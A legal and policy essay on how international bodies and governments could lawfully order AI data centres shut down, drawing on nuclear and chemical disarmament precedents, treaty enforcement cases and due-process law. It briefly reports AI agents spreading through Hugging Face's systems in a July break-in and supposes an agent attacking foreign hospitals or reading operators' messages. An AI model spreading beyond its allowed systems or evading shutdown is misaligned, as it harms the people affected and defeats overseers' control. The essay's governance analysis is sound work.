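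This disarmament was remarkable, but it covered only what Syria had declared. In April 2017 sarin killed more than 80 people in the Syrian town of Khan Shaykhun, and investigators from the UN and the OPCW held the Syrian government responsible. Syria had either kept some of its old stock or made more.

The Council had warned in Resolution 2118 that it would impose measures if Syria broke the terms, but that required another vote. In February 2017 Russia and China vetoed sanctions over earlier chemical attacks. Russia had helped make the removal possible, but it then protected Syria from penalties for breaking the terms. An AI company in the United States or China would be even better protected, because its own government could veto measures against it.

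### North Korea's frozen reactor

North Korea froze its plutonium programme under a 1994 deal with the United States. It agreed to keep a small reactor at Yongbyon switched off, to close the plant that could extract plutonium from used fuel and to stop building two larger reactors. In return it would receive 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year and, eventually, two reactors of a type less suited to making weapons. IAEA inspectors stayed at the site and used seals and cameras to confirm that nothing restarted.

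The freeze held for eight years. During that time, about 8,000 used fuel rods containing enough plutonium for roughly five bombs sat in sealed cans at Yongbyon.

In late 2002 American officials accused North Korea of secretly working on uranium enrichment, the oil deliveries stopped, and the deal collapsed. On 12 December North Korea announced that it would restart the reactor. About ten days later its staff began breaking seals and disabling cameras, and the last inspectors left on 31 December. The reactor was running again by the end of February, and North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon in October 2006.

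The inspectors could see the freeze ending but could not stop it. North Korea could also resume its nuclear work quickly because the reactor and the fuel rods had stayed in the country. A government that ordered inspectors out of an idle data centre could restart it even faster if the chips were still in their racks and the power supply was intact.

### Uranium shipped out of Iran

In July 2015 Iran agreed with six world powers to limit its nuclear programme in exchange for sanctions relief. It had to reduce its stock of enriched uranium to 300 kilograms, and on 28 December a ship carried more than 11 tonnes of low-enriched uranium material to Russia. Iran received natural uranium in return. Workers also removed the core vessel of the unfinished Arak reactor and filled it with concrete. Surplus centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, went into storage under IAEA monitoring.

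President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in May 2018, and Iran began exceeding the limits in 2019. By June 2025, when Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites, the IAEA estimated that Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, close to weapons grade. The shipment to Russia had removed an earlier stockpile, but Iran had kept the centrifuges and engineers it needed to produce more.

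### Two powers that exist mainly on paper

The International Seabed Authority regulates mining on the ocean floor beyond national jurisdiction. Article 162 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea allows the Authority's Council to issue emergency orders, including orders to suspend operations, to prevent serious harm to the marine environment. The Authority's exploration rules also allow its Secretary-General to take temporary measures for up to 90 days while the Council decides what to do.

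This arrangement suits an AI emergency better than Article 83 does. A threat of harm is enough to trigger it, one official can act at once, and the measures lapse unless a larger body replaces them. But the Council appears never to have issued an emergency order, and its contractors have so far mainly explored the seabed and tested equipment.

Companies need a contract from the Authority to mine, and no country owns the seabed it governs, so no host government can obstruct it. An AI inspectorate would also lack that advantage, because data centres stand on national territory. The Authority's system still depends on countries accepting it. The United States has not joined the convention. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up seabed mining permits under American law, and the Authority could not suspend those permits.

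Article XII of the IAEA's founding Statute contains an early version of sequestration. It lets the IAEA require a country whose project it safeguards to deposit surplus fissile material with the agency, to prevent stockpiling. The country can ask for the material back for peaceful use. The IAEA has never used this power. Government experts discussed an international plutonium store between 1978 and 1982 but could not agree on one. Countries with plutonium did not want to ask an international body for permission to use it. AI developers would probably feel the same about their weights, which they may want to use every day.

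### Why governments and companies complied

| Case | Main reason for compliance | Who did the physical work | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lingen, 1990 | European law, and a cooperative company | Plant staff, under administrators | 97 days from the report to the administrators' arrival |
| Iraq, 1991–1994 | Defeat in war and an embargo | Russian contractors, with Iraqi help | 34 months from the resolution to the last flight |
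| Syria, 2013–2014 | Threat of American strikes and pressure from Russia | Syrian forces, then foreign ships | 9 months from the resolution to the last shipload |
| North Korea, 1994 | Promise of oil and reactors | North Korean staff | About a month from the deal to a confirmed freeze |
| Iran, 2015 | Relief from sanctions | Iranian staff and a Russian-bound ship | Five and a half months from the deal to the shipment |

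The arrangements in North Korea and Iran depended mainly on consent, and they failed once one side no longer thought the bargain worthwhile. Syria consented under the threat of bombing. Iraq is the only one of these cases in which an international body took control of a country's materials mainly because the country, defeated in war, had lost the power to refuse. An AI treaty should not depend on defeating the United States or China in the same way.

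The European model is the most promising of these because it does not need a new bargain for every case. Germany had accepted the Commission's powers long before the pallet went missing, and a court it already recognised could settle the dispute. Kilb credits Euratom's powers for the fact that no major diversion of nuclear material had come to light since 1958, though another reason is that most European operators had little to gain from diverting any. Euratom's members were also close allies building a common market, whereas the countries with the most advanced AI are rivals, and neither the United States nor China accepts a court with that kind of authority over its companies.

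All five cases also moved far too slowly for an emergency like the July break-in at Hugging Face, where the agents spread within hours. In such an emergency, the operator or a national authority would have to carry out the initial shutdown or disconnection. The precedents are more useful for what comes afterwards, such as taking custody of equipment, supervising repairs or setting conditions for a restart.

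### Uranium and model weights

Nuclear inspectors can do their job largely because uranium is scarce and they can weigh it. They compare a plant's records with the material it holds, and a large difference suggests that some is missing. Once the last flight had taken Iraq's fuel to Russia, Iraq no longer had it. But a model's weights can be copied without changing the original, so an inspector who finds the expected file on the expected disk still doesn't know whether there are copies elsewhere.

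Lingen shows that even weighing has limits. A plant with trained staff, radiation labels and detailed records lost 147 kilograms of uranium for four days, and staff found out only because the recipient happened to check. If model weights were uploaded by accident, no radiation alarm would alert the recipient.

AI chips resemble uranium more closely than model weights do. They are expensive physical objects that an inspector can count, and a few companies make the most advanced ones. If an international body removed chips from a country, that country's supply would shrink. The drafts from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute mostly leave chips in place under monitoring, which is closer to the freeze in North Korea than to the removals from Iraq.

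*How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, draws on a database of 33 arms control treaties and identifies three other weaknesses in the comparison. AI abilities change every 6 to 24 months, whereas the chemical weapons inspection rules of 1997 still largely hold. Inspectors at the IAEA and OPCW earn about $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI developers may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon, but sarin has no civilian use.

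Inspectors in Iraq already faced the problem of dual use, though the comparison with sarin suggests it is newer. They had to judge reactor fuel and machine tools, which also have ordinary uses. Their task was easier in one respect, because a machine tool's precision changes little between inspections, whereas a data centre can switch from serving a chatbot to training a forbidden model in the time it takes to load new software. Andersson Sundén and colleagues therefore recommend continuous monitoring, with unusual computing activity automatically triggering an inspection. They note that governments have tended not to demand a challenge inspection when the suspected violator has a powerful ally, and an automatic trigger would spare governments from making the accusation.

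## Where would an international order get its legal force?

The legal power to stop a data centre could come from a treaty, a decision of the UN Security Council or the law of the country where the data centre stands. In the United States, a treaty or Council decision would usually depend on domestic law. Both place duties on governments, and a government needs a power in its own law before it can make a private company switch anything off.

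Suppose inspectors find a prohibited training run at a data centre campus in Texas. The operator's shift engineer can end it by opening the breakers that cut electricity to each hall. Doing so may ruin a customer's work and break the operator's contracts, so the operator will want to know whether a court would uphold an order to shut down.

| Stage | Treaty alone | Security Council | Treaty with a domestic statute |
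|---|---|---|---|
| Finding | Inspectors report to the treaty's council | A government brings the inspectors' finding to the Council | Inspectors report to the US national authority |
| Decision | The treaty's council tells the US to stop the run | At least nine of 15 members vote for a binding measure | A US official checks the finding |
| Order to the operator | A US official, if some other law gives the power | The President, under a 1945 law on UN sanctions | The same US official |
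| Opening the breakers | The operator's engineer | The operator's engineer | The operator's engineer, after a court order if the operator refuses |
| Where it can fail | A veto in the treaty's council, a government refusal or a lack of domestic power | A veto by any of five countries, a presidential refusal or the limits of the 1945 law | A refusal by the official or the President, a court ruling or repeal by Congress |

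### Consent in a treaty

A government can agree in advance to obey an international body, but the treaty has to make that clear, because a government can let a body rule on a question without promising to do what it rules. The MIRI drafts come close to a firm promise in their rule on powering off suspect chips. But a treaty like this mainly creates duties between governments. The drafts neither name an American official who could give the Texas operator an order nor set a penalty for ignoring one.

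### An order from the Security Council

Chapter VII of the United Nations Charter lets the Security Council act once it determines that there is a threat to international peace. The Council has interpreted that phrase broadly, and in 2014 applied it to the Ebola outbreak in West Africa. Article 41 then allows measures short of force, including the "complete or partial interruption" of "telegraphic, radio, and other means of communication". This 1945 wording describes network disconnection quite well. The article lists these measures only as examples, so the Council could presumably order a power shutdown too.

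All UN members must carry out the Security Council's binding decisions, which prevail over their duties under other treaties. The great weakness is the veto, which the United States or China could use to protect its own data centres. The Council would therefore be most useful against countries that have few of the largest AI data centres and no powerful ally.

If the United States let a resolution pass, the President could act under the *United Nations Participation Act*, which lets the President regulate or prohibit communications and economic relations to apply an Article 41 decision. The act mainly covers dealings between the United States and foreign countries or people. Cutting the campus's foreign traffic would clearly fit, but stopping a training run that uses American chips, staff and electricity might not. The government could rely on a phrase about property under American jurisdiction,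 and the operator could reply that the whole section is about foreign dealings. The President could also decline to act, because the act says "may".

### Two American cases

The US Constitution makes treaties part of the law of the land, but the US Supreme Court's *Medellin v. Texas* (2008) shows why that may not be enough. In 2004 the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, ruled that the United States had failed to tell 51 arrested Mexicans that they could contact their consulate. It said they were entitled to a review of their convictions and sentences. One of them was José Medellín, whom Texas had sentenced to death for murder. President George W. Bush told the state courts to comply. The Texas Court of Criminal Appeals refused, and the Supreme Court ruled for Texas.

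The justices accepted that the ruling bound the United States internationally. But they held that American courts can enforce a treaty only if Congress has passed a law to implement it or the treaty is "self-executing", meaning that it shows an intention to take effect automatically and the Senate approves it on that basis. Under the UN Charter, each country "undertakes to comply" with the international court's decisions, which the justices read as a promise of future political action. The President could not turn that promise into domestic law by himself, because that power belongs to Congress. Texas executed Medellín in August 2008.

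An AI stop order could fail in the same way. Even a President who wanted to carry out the inspectorate's order would need some other legal power to make an unwilling operator comply. The Supreme Court also noted that American courts do not generally enforce foreign judgments that order someone to do or stop doing something. They are more willing to enforce judgments for money.

Negotiators could try to write a self-executing AI treaty, which would need the approval of two-thirds of the Senate. The legal force of decisions that the treaty's members made later might still be in doubt. Decisions of this kind were at issue in *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006), a case in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington that hears many challenges to government agencies.

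The case concerned the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer. It bans rich countries from producing the pesticide methyl bromide, except for critical uses that the treaty's members agree on. In 2004 the members allowed the United States 8,942 tonnes for 2005, of which 7,659 could be newly produced, and said that each country should take its existing stocks into account. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) approved the full amounts. The Natural Resources Defense Council, a campaign group, sued, arguing that the agency had not properly counted the stocks.

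The judges held that the members' decisions were not law that an American court could enforce. They imagined a treaty on saving fuel whose members later met and agreed on a speed limit of 45 miles an hour, and said nobody would think this had changed the limit in the United States. If such decisions were law, Congress would have handed lawmaking to an international body or let others amend a treaty without the Senate. The judges avoided ruling on whether the Constitution allows that, and called the decisions political commitments.

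Opinio Juris' *NRDC v. EPA* (2006) questioned whether such decisions are only political. The Supreme Court later gave that doubt some support in *Medellin*, where it accepted that an international ruling can bind the United States without binding its courts. Either way, the result would be the same for the engineer in Texas.

Judge Harry Edwards agreed with the outcome but stressed that it was narrow. He wrote that the treaty's members had filled a gap in its text rather than interpreted its words or settled a dispute. He left open how courts should treat a ruling from a tribunal that the United States had agreed to obey. An AI inspectorate's finding that one site had broken a stated rule would look more like such a ruling, so a US court might be more willing to enforce it. A decision by the inspectorate's director to lower the limit on training runs everywhere would look more like the imaginary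 speed limit.

### A statute that could answer both courts

Congress could remove most of these doubts in advance by legislating as it did for the ozone treaty. The US Code defines the Montreal Protocol to include "adjustments" that its members later adopt, so the EPA must follow those as part of the treaty. Section 606 of the Clean Air Act, in the US Code's *The Public Health and Welfare*, also requires the EPA to issue stricter rules if the treaty is changed to phase out a chemical faster than American law does. In *Protection of Stratospheric Ozone* (1993), the agency drew on that section to bring forward the phase-out of several chemicals. The conditions on methyl bromide failed in court because they were not "adjustments" and Congress had made no similar provision for them.

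Section 606 is too slow for an emergency because the EPA must first give notice and invite public comment. But its structure would suit a stop order, because an international decision triggers a duty that an American official performs under American law.

The *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998* sets out the procedures that section 606 lacks. It makes the State Department the national authority for the chemical weapons treaty. International inspectors need the department's authorisation to inspect an American site, and an FBI agent accompanies every team. The government must normally tell a site's owner about a routine inspection within six hours of learning of it. It can ask a court to forbid work on chemical weapons, and after a conviction it can take the property involved. However, the act does not require anyone to close a plant because international inspectors have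 found a violation. American officials would have to decide to go to court.

An AI statute could combine the two models. Congress would list the facilities and kinds of findings covered, name the responsible official, and require that official to issue a stop order within perhaps six hours of a valid finding. The official would check that the finding concerned the right site and a treaty rule, but would not repeat the inspectors' technical work. If the operator refused to stop, a federal judge could order it to comply and send marshals to the site.

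The difficult choice is how much freedom to give the official. If the official had to obey every finding, the operator could argue that Congress had given federal power to foreigners. The Constitution requires people who exercise significant federal authority to hold office under its appointment rules, and international inspectors would not. If the official could refuse for any reason, the order would depend on politics again. A short list of written grounds for refusal is probably the best compromise, with Congress itself setting any limits on training runs. Congress could still undo this arrangement, because American courts follow a later statute over an earlier treaty.

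### How the European Union differs

EU regulations apply directly in every member state, and a European Commission decision addressed to a company binds that company without a vote in any national parliament. The Commission's order to the nuclear fuel plant at Lingen worked in much the same way. European judges have also been readier than American ones to enforce decisions by treaty bodies. In *Sevince* (1990), the EU's Court of Justice held that people could rely in national courts on decisions of a joint council set up by treaty between the European Community and Turkey, if those decisions were sufficiently clear.

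An order against a data centre in Ireland could therefore pass from the inspectorate to the Commission, which would send the operator a binding decision. The EU would first have to join the treaty and give the Commission this power, because the AI Act lets it act against models but not buildings. The Commission could fine an operator that refused, but it has no police, so only the Irish authorities could force their way in and cut the power.

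EU law also limits how much power the Commission could pass on. Under the *Meroni* judgment of 1958, EU institutions cannot give outside bodies wide discretion over policy. The Court of Justice took a more flexible view in 2014, in a case about the European Securities and Markets Authority. This EU agency can ban short selling (betting that a price will fall) in an emergency if national regulators have not done enough. Britain objected that the agency had too much discretion, but the judges upheld the power because the law set detailed conditions and courts could review each ban. The bans also expire after three months unless the agency renews them.

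An AI stop order could follow the same pattern, although the Court would probably be stricter with a body outside the EU. European judges could also review how the EU implements an order from the Security Council, as they did with UN sanctions in the *Kadi* cases.

### Military sites and data embassies

Governments are least likely to accept orders about computers they run for their armed forces and intelligence agencies. The US Code's *National security exception* (2019) lets the President refuse a chemical weapons inspection at any American facility if he determines that it "may pose a threat" to national security interests. The EU's AI Act excludes military and national security uses, and Euratom's inspectors have no authority over nuclear material meant for defence.

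The same exceptions in an AI treaty would leave a large gap, because a military data centre can use the same chips as a commercial one and a government could move a forbidden project there. Intelligence agencies also buy computing from commercial cloud companies, so the exceptions might cover part of an ordinary data centre campus. A treaty could keep inspectors out of secret rooms but still apply stop orders to the machines inside. Military staff would cut the power at the breakers, and inspectors outside could check that it had gone off. This would still depend on a government's willingness to stop its own project.

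Some governments also keep computers in another country with protection like that of an embassy. Estonia has a "data embassy" in Luxembourg that stores backups of important data and can run its most critical services. *Data embassy*, a page on Estonia's own e-Estonia site, calls this "something completely new under international law". It was unclear whether the usual diplomatic rules would protect servers. Laura Kask explains in Microsoft's *Diplomatic immunity for data* that Estonia didn't want to be the first to test the question in court, so it negotiated a separate agreement.

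Estonia's 2017 agreement with Luxembourg, reproduced in *Luxembourg Info Agreement* (2022), makes the premises holding Estonia's data "inviolable" and exempts them from search and requisition. No Luxembourg official, including a judge or police officer, can enter the premises or read the data without Estonia's approval, according to Euronews (2019). Monaco opened a similar site in Luxembourg in July 2021, according to the Government of Luxembourg's *E-embassies in Luxembourg*.

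If a dangerous AI system were running on such servers, Luxembourg could not lawfully send in an engineer. It might cut the power or the cables from outside the room, but Estonia could call that a breach too, because the agreement obliges Luxembourg to provide the premises "in full working condition".

An AI treaty could solve the problem of data embassies between its members. Each member would promise to carry out stop orders on its own servers abroad, and to let the host country cut the power from outside if it failed to. A non-member's data embassy would keep its protection unless the Security Council intervened. Existing data embassies are for government services rather than large AI models, but Saudi Arabia published a draft law in 2025 that would offer foreign governments similar rights over data centres there.

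### Foreign companies and countries outside the treaty

An ordinary foreign company has no such immunity. If an American firm runs a data centre in a member state, that state can order it to stop, whether or not the United States has joined the treaty. This could matter a great deal, because American companies run many data centres abroad. But the American government might retaliate, and the company could move its model to a data centre in the United States.

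The company might also claim compensation from the host under an investment treaty. As the US Supreme Court noted in *Medellin*, Congress requires American courts to enforce the money awards of one important group of investment tribunals as if they were final judgments of a state court. An award for the company's losses could therefore have a firmer legal basis in the United States than the inspectorate's order to shut the site down.

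A treaty cannot place duties on a country that has not agreed to it. The MIRI Technical Governance Team argues that a coalition could still make it very hard for outsiders to build superintelligent AI by denying them advanced chips and chip-making machines, banning imports of their AI services and forbidding its own citizens to help with their research. Members would gain access to the coalition's computers for safe uses. The chip supply is concentrated enough to make cutting off outsiders plausible. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of one essential machine, and the Taiwanese company TSMC produces almost all of the main processors. But these controls would do little about chips that a country already had until they wore out or became obsolete.

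### What other states may do if a government refuses

Countries can always respond with unfriendly acts that break no legal duty, such as ending voluntary aid or expelling diplomats. Refusing to sell chips usually counts too, though a trade agreement may limit it. These acts don't require a prior violation, so they are the safest measures against a country outside the treaty.

If a government breaks a duty, the states it injures can take countermeasures, acts that would normally be illegal but that the law permits to make the other side comply. The UN's International Law Commission set out the main conditions in 2001. The injured state must first ask the other to comply and offer to negotiate, though it can take urgent steps to protect its rights. Countermeasures must be proportionate and, as far as possible, reversible, and they must end once the other side complies. They cannot involve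 force or violate basic human rights or the protection of embassies.

These conditions favour some shutdown methods over others. Remotely suspending a data centre's network links for a few days might qualify as a countermeasure, whereas deleting its only copy of a model's weights would be hard to reverse. Cutting off a shared campus could be disproportionate if hospitals depended on it. The most familiar countermeasure, refusing to perform the same duty that the other side has broken, would make matters worse here because it would mean starting another dangerous training run.

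A state that had not joined the treaty would not break it by training a huge model, so other states would have no obvious right to take countermeasures. That would change if the model started attacking people abroad. The *Corfu Channel* case of 1949 arose after mines in Albanian waters damaged British warships. The International Court of Justice held that a state must not knowingly let its territory be used to violate other states' rights. Even a non-member would probably break that rule if it knew an agent was attacking foreign hospitals from a local data centre and refused to stop it, despite being able to.

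In a grave and imminent emergency, a state could also plead necessity. This defence can excuse an otherwise illegal act against a country that has done nothing wrong. But the act must be the only way to protect an essential interest, and it must not seriously harm an essential interest of the other country.

The limits on force are much stricter. The UN Charter bans force unless the Security Council authorises it or a state is defending itself against an armed attack, and a state that acts in self-defence must report to the Council immediately. The ban covers every kind of weapon, as Just Security points out. A cyber operation would probably count as force if it made a data centre's transformers explode, but probably not if it switched off the servers for an hour.

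A training run is not an armed attack, whatever its purpose. Some governments claim a right to strike first when an attack is about to happen, but that would be hard to show while a model is still in training. An AI system that was already killing people on a large scale might justify self-defence. The July break-in at Hugging Face fell far short of that. Even if self-defence were justified, lawyers disagree about whether a state may strike inside a country that failed to stop the attack but did not direct it.

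The MIRI drafts would go well beyond these limits by letting members destroy AI hardware in any country. Countries that had not joined would not have consented to this, and although members might be said to have consented by joining, the UN Charter prevails over any treaty that conflicts with it. Scher and colleagues cite the airstrikes on Iran as a precedent, but many international lawyers considered those strikes illegal.

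## What process is owed to operators and bystanders?

An order to stop a data centre may come too late if officials must hold a hearing first, but if they can act without one, a mistaken order may ruin a business before anyone hears its side. Two incidents in 2026 show these dangers. In July, OpenAI's agents spread through Hugging Face's systems within hours. In June, the US government made Anthropic withdraw two models on evidence that the company disputed, and customers around the world lost access to them for 18 days.

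American and European courts broadly agree that a government may act first in a real emergency, but must then give the owner a prompt hearing before somebody who can reverse the order. The harder questions are how soon the hearing must take place, what evidence the owner can see and who pays if the order was wrong.

### Acting first under American law

The Fifth Amendment forbids the federal government to deprive anyone, including a company, of property without "due process of law". Courts usually decide how much process that requires with a test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). Officials had stopped George Eldridge's disability benefits after reviewing his file, and he argued that they owed him a hearing first. The Supreme Court weighed:

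- the private interest at stake;
- the risk that the existing procedure would produce a mistake, and how far an extra safeguard would reduce that risk;
- the government's interest, including the cost of the extra safeguard.

Eldridge lost, partly because officials relied mainly on written medical reports and would pay him the missing money if he won a later hearing.

An AI company couldn't recover so easily, because customers who leave during a shutdown may not come back. The risk of a mistake is also higher when officials have only a few hours to interpret a model's strange behaviour. But the public interest in speed may be enormous. The test therefore favours safeguards that take little time. A ten-minute call to the operator could reveal that the breakers also feed a hospital's servers. Officials would have a good reason to skip the call only if the AI system might be reading the operator's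 messages.

The closest precedent for an immediate stop order is *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981). A 1977 law requires federal officials to halt a surface mine at once if a violation creates an immediate danger to the public or threatens significant, imminent environmental harm. Virginia mine owners argued that the criteria were too vague and the review too slow. The trial judge agreed, but the Supreme Court reversed his decision. It compared the mining orders to earlier emergency powers over spoiled food, mislabelled drugs and failing banks.

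The safeguards after the order mattered a great deal. An operator could ask for temporary relief, the government had to answer within five days, and the operator could then go to court. Under the same law, an order lapses after 30 days unless officials hold a public hearing at or near the mine. The owners pointed out that appeals had overturned some of the inspectors' orders, but the justices took this as evidence that the appeals process worked.

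An AI law modelled on the mining law would probably survive a similar challenge. But its triggers would have to be clear, and "loss of control" is a much less familiar idea than an unstable slope above a village. The review would also have to come in time to be useful. *Barry v. Barchi* (1979) concerned a harness-racing trainer whom New York had suspended for 15 days after a drug test on his horse. The Supreme Court allowed the immediate suspension but held that the state had violated the Constitution by not assuring him a prompt hearing afterwards, since he could have served the whole suspension before anyone ruled on it.

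### Appeals in the two leading texts

Under the AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917 in the US House of Representatives, a company would have 48 hours after receiving an order to petition the Secretary of Homeland Security to reconsider it. The order would remain in effect while the Secretary considered the petition. The Secretary would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The company would also have 60 days to ask the D.C. Circuit to review the order.

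The mining law also has a five-day limit, but its orders lapse after 30 days if officials fail to hold a hearing. Under the bill, a Secretary who ignored an AI company's petition would win automatically, and orders have no end date. A company with revenue of $50 billion a year that petitioned at the last moment could wait seven days for an answer. If the order stopped all its services, it would lose about $960 million in sales during that time.

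The Secretary would be reviewing the Secretary's own decision, so court review matters more. Nothing in the bill clearly requires a company to petition before it sues, or stops the judges from suspending an order under their general powers. But the bill sets no deadline for the court and doesn't say how closely the judges should examine the evidence. They would normally ask whether the decision was reasonable given the information the Secretary had, which may be very little in an emergency.

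The bill does not expressly entitle the company to written reasons. The Secretary would have to explain the decision in a report to Congress, but the bill sets no deadline for it. Freedom of information laws would not apply to the private information that companies submitted. This exemption would protect trade secrets and details of security flaws, but make it harder for customers and journalists to judge whether an order was justified.

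Britain's NC12 amendment relies more on political scrutiny. The text in UK Parliament's *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (2026) requires a minister who directs a shutdown to report to Parliament within seven days, with reasons, and to take reasonable steps to arrange a debate in each House. A debate could embarrass a minister who had made a mistake, but it would not reverse the shutdown.

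NC12 also provides for written notice, an application to the High Court and compensation, but these rights apply only to its powers to enforce operators' duties, not to the minister's main power to direct an emergency shutdown.

If officials closed a data centre because its operator had neglected its drills, the operator would have a right to written reasons and could ask the High Court for compensation. Oddly, the amendment would give neither right to an operator that the minister shut down even though it had followed every rule. That operator could still seek judicial review, in which a court can cancel an unlawful decision, but English courts rarely award damages for unlawful decisions. The drafters could fix this by extending the notice and compensation clauses to shutdown directions.

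| Safeguard | AI Kill Switch Act | NC12 shutdown direction | NC12 enforcement powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasons for the operator | Not required | Not required, though Parliament receives reasons | Required as soon as reasonably practicable |
| First review | The Secretary, within five days | None in the text | High Court |
| Suspension during an appeal | Not by petition to the Secretary | Not mentioned | Not automatic, though the High Court has wide powers |
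| Specific right to go to court | D.C. Circuit, within 60 days | None; ordinary judicial review | High Court |
| Automatic expiry | None | None | None |
| Compensation | None | None | At the High Court's discretion |
| Report to the legislature | Yes, with no deadline | Within seven days | Not required |

Newer American proposals might do better. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) promises "due process" and "targeted emergency authority" over models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". That wording is close to the test in the mining law. Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). A hearing before the decision is much easier to arrange at that stage, because nobody depends on the model yet and a few weeks'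 delay is unlikely to destroy the company.

### Property and secret evidence in Europe

Britain and every EU country are parties to the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects the possessions of companies as well as people and requires a fair hearing before an independent tribunal in disputes over civil rights. The European Court of Human Rights has accepted that some parts of a fair hearing may have to wait when a measure must be taken quickly to be effective, but the judge must still be independent and impartial.

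The European Court of Human Rights also ruled against Bulgaria in 2005 for closing a bank with too little process. Bulgaria's central bank had revoked Capital Bank's licence in 1997, and the courts that wound up the bank treated the central bank's finding of insolvency as final. The human rights court said that even if the central bank had needed to act without warning, the state could have provided a proper review afterwards. An AI law would probably fail in the same way if judges had to accept an inspectorate's technical finding without examining it.

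Moldova lost a similar case in 2008. Its telecoms regulator had invalidated the licences of Megadat.com, the country's largest internet provider, because the company had not reported a change of address. The regulator had treated other companies with similar failings more leniently. The judges found the measure disproportionate and criticised Moldova's courts for not seriously examining the company's case.

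The *Kadi* judgments of the EU's Court of Justice concern decisions by an international body. In October 2001 a committee of the UN Security Council listed Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi businessman, as a suspected supporter of al-Qaeda, and the EU froze his assets. The Court of Justice struck down the freeze against him in 2008. It accepted that the EU could not warn him in advance, because he could then have moved his money. But the EU had not told him afterwards what the evidence against him was, so he had no real chance to answer it.

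The European Commission then sent Kadi a short summary of the UN committee's reasons and kept the freeze in place. In 2013 the Court ruled for him again. It said European judges must check whether at least one of the stated reasons has a solid factual basis, and the EU must produce the supporting evidence. Judges can examine secret evidence without showing it to the person concerned, but if the authorities withhold it from the judges too, the judges must decide without it. The Court found that one of the allegations was too vague and that the EU had produced no evidence to support the others. The UN had already removed Kadi from its list in October 2012, 11 years after adding him.

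Suppose an international inspectorate, relying on American intelligence, reported a forbidden training run in Ireland, and the Commission ordered the operator to stop. Under *Kadi*, the Commission could probably act without warning, but it would then have to give the operator reasons and satisfy European judges that the facts supported them. If the United States refused to let the judges see the intelligence, the order would stand only if the other evidence was strong enough.

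### Who pays for a mistaken order?

The US Constitution requires the government to pay "just compensation" when it takes private property for public use. Two wartime mining cases suggest that compensation for AI operators would depend heavily on who controlled the property.

In October 1942 the US government ordered gold mines to close so that their workers could move to more useful jobs. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Central Eureka Mining* (1958) that the owners were entitled to no compensation, because the government had not taken possession of their mines or equipment. The government did take possession of coal mines in 1943 to prevent a strike, although the companies' managers largely went on running them. In *United States v. Pewee Coal* (1951), the Court upheld an award for one owner's operating losses.

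A stop order is more like the closure of the gold mines, because the company keeps its chips and weights but cannot use them. Sequestration looks more like the seizure of the coal mines, because the government or an international body would control the weights. The Supreme Court has treated trade secrets as property since 1984, and weights that a company keeps secret would probably qualify.

American courts can also treat a rule as a taking if it goes too far. They consider the economic loss, the owner's reasonable expectations and the character of the government's action. A stop order lasting a few days would be unlikely to qualify. In 2002 the Supreme Court held that even a 32-month ban on building around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking.

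The government has another defence in an emergency. The US Army destroyed oil depots in Manila in December 1941 to keep them from the advancing Japanese, and in *United States v. Caltex* (1952) the Supreme Court held that the government owed no compensation for them. If officials had to wipe a system to stop an attack, the government would no doubt cite that case. The defence would be much weaker if the danger turned out to be imaginary.

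European human rights law makes a similar distinction. A state that permanently deprives an owner of property must normally pay an amount reasonably related to its value, but a temporary restriction on use may require no payment.

Congress or Parliament could provide more compensation than the courts do. A company that expected compensation for a mistaken order would have less reason to resist it, and the public would share the cost of a measure meant to protect everyone. The usual objection is that officials worried about the cost might wait too long to act. A sensible law might pay the operator only if the order was unjustified and the operator was not at fault, since a company shouldn't profit from an emergency its own carelessness caused. The law might compensate innocent tenants whether or not the operator was paid.

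### The customers in the next hall

On 2 April 2009 FBI agents raided Core IP Networks, a data centre company in Dallas, during an investigation into suspected fraud against phone companies. They took equipment belonging to many of its customers. Matthew Simpson, the chief executive, said nearly 50 businesses had lost access to their email and data. He also said the raid had affected emergency calls, because many of his customers were phone companies. Liquid Motors, a customer that ran inventory and marketing systems for car dealers, asked a federal judge to order the FBI to return its servers immediately. The judge refused, but the FBI promised to copy the company's data for it.

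The Megaupload case shows that customers can lose access to their data even if nobody removes the machines. In January 2012 American prosecutors charged the file-sharing company with copyright crimes and shut down its service. Megaupload had leased more than 1,000 servers from Carpathia Hosting in Virginia. The government copied some of the data and then told the court it no longer needed the servers. Carpathia said storing them cost $9,000 a day. Kyle Goodwin, who filmed school sports in Ohio and had kept his videos on Megaupload, asked the court to return them and was still trying to get them back years later. A hosting company in the Netherlands deleted the data on 630 other Megaupload servers in 2013.

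Carpathia's problem could easily recur in an AI shutdown. The AI Kill Switch Act would require a company to preserve a model's weights and records, but the company may keep them on rented machines. The bill does not settle who would pay the rent if the company ran out of money.

American law gives innocent owners little protection when the government acts against someone else. AmeriSource, a drug wholesaler, had supplied a pharmacy that came under criminal investigation. The government seized about $150,000 worth of AmeriSource's drugs as evidence and kept them until they expired. A federal appeals court ruled in 2008 that this was not a taking, although the government never accused the company of anything.

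Customers may not have a right to a hearing. In *O'Bannon v. Town Court Nursing Center* (1980), the government had decided to stop funding a Philadelphia nursing home, which meant that many residents would have to move. The Supreme Court held that the residents had no constitutional right to a hearing, because the government had acted against the home and harmed them only indirectly. By the same reasoning, a hospital that used a commercial model could not demand a hearing when officials switched the model off. The hospital would have a better claim if officials cut the power to its own servers in a shared building, because the order would then affect its property directly.

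The AI Kill Switch Act gives a right of appeal only to the company that received the order. A customer might try to sue under general administrative law, but the government could rely on a 1984 Supreme Court case. The Court held that consumers could not challenge a federal order on milk prices, because Congress had given that right to the dairy firms that handled the milk.

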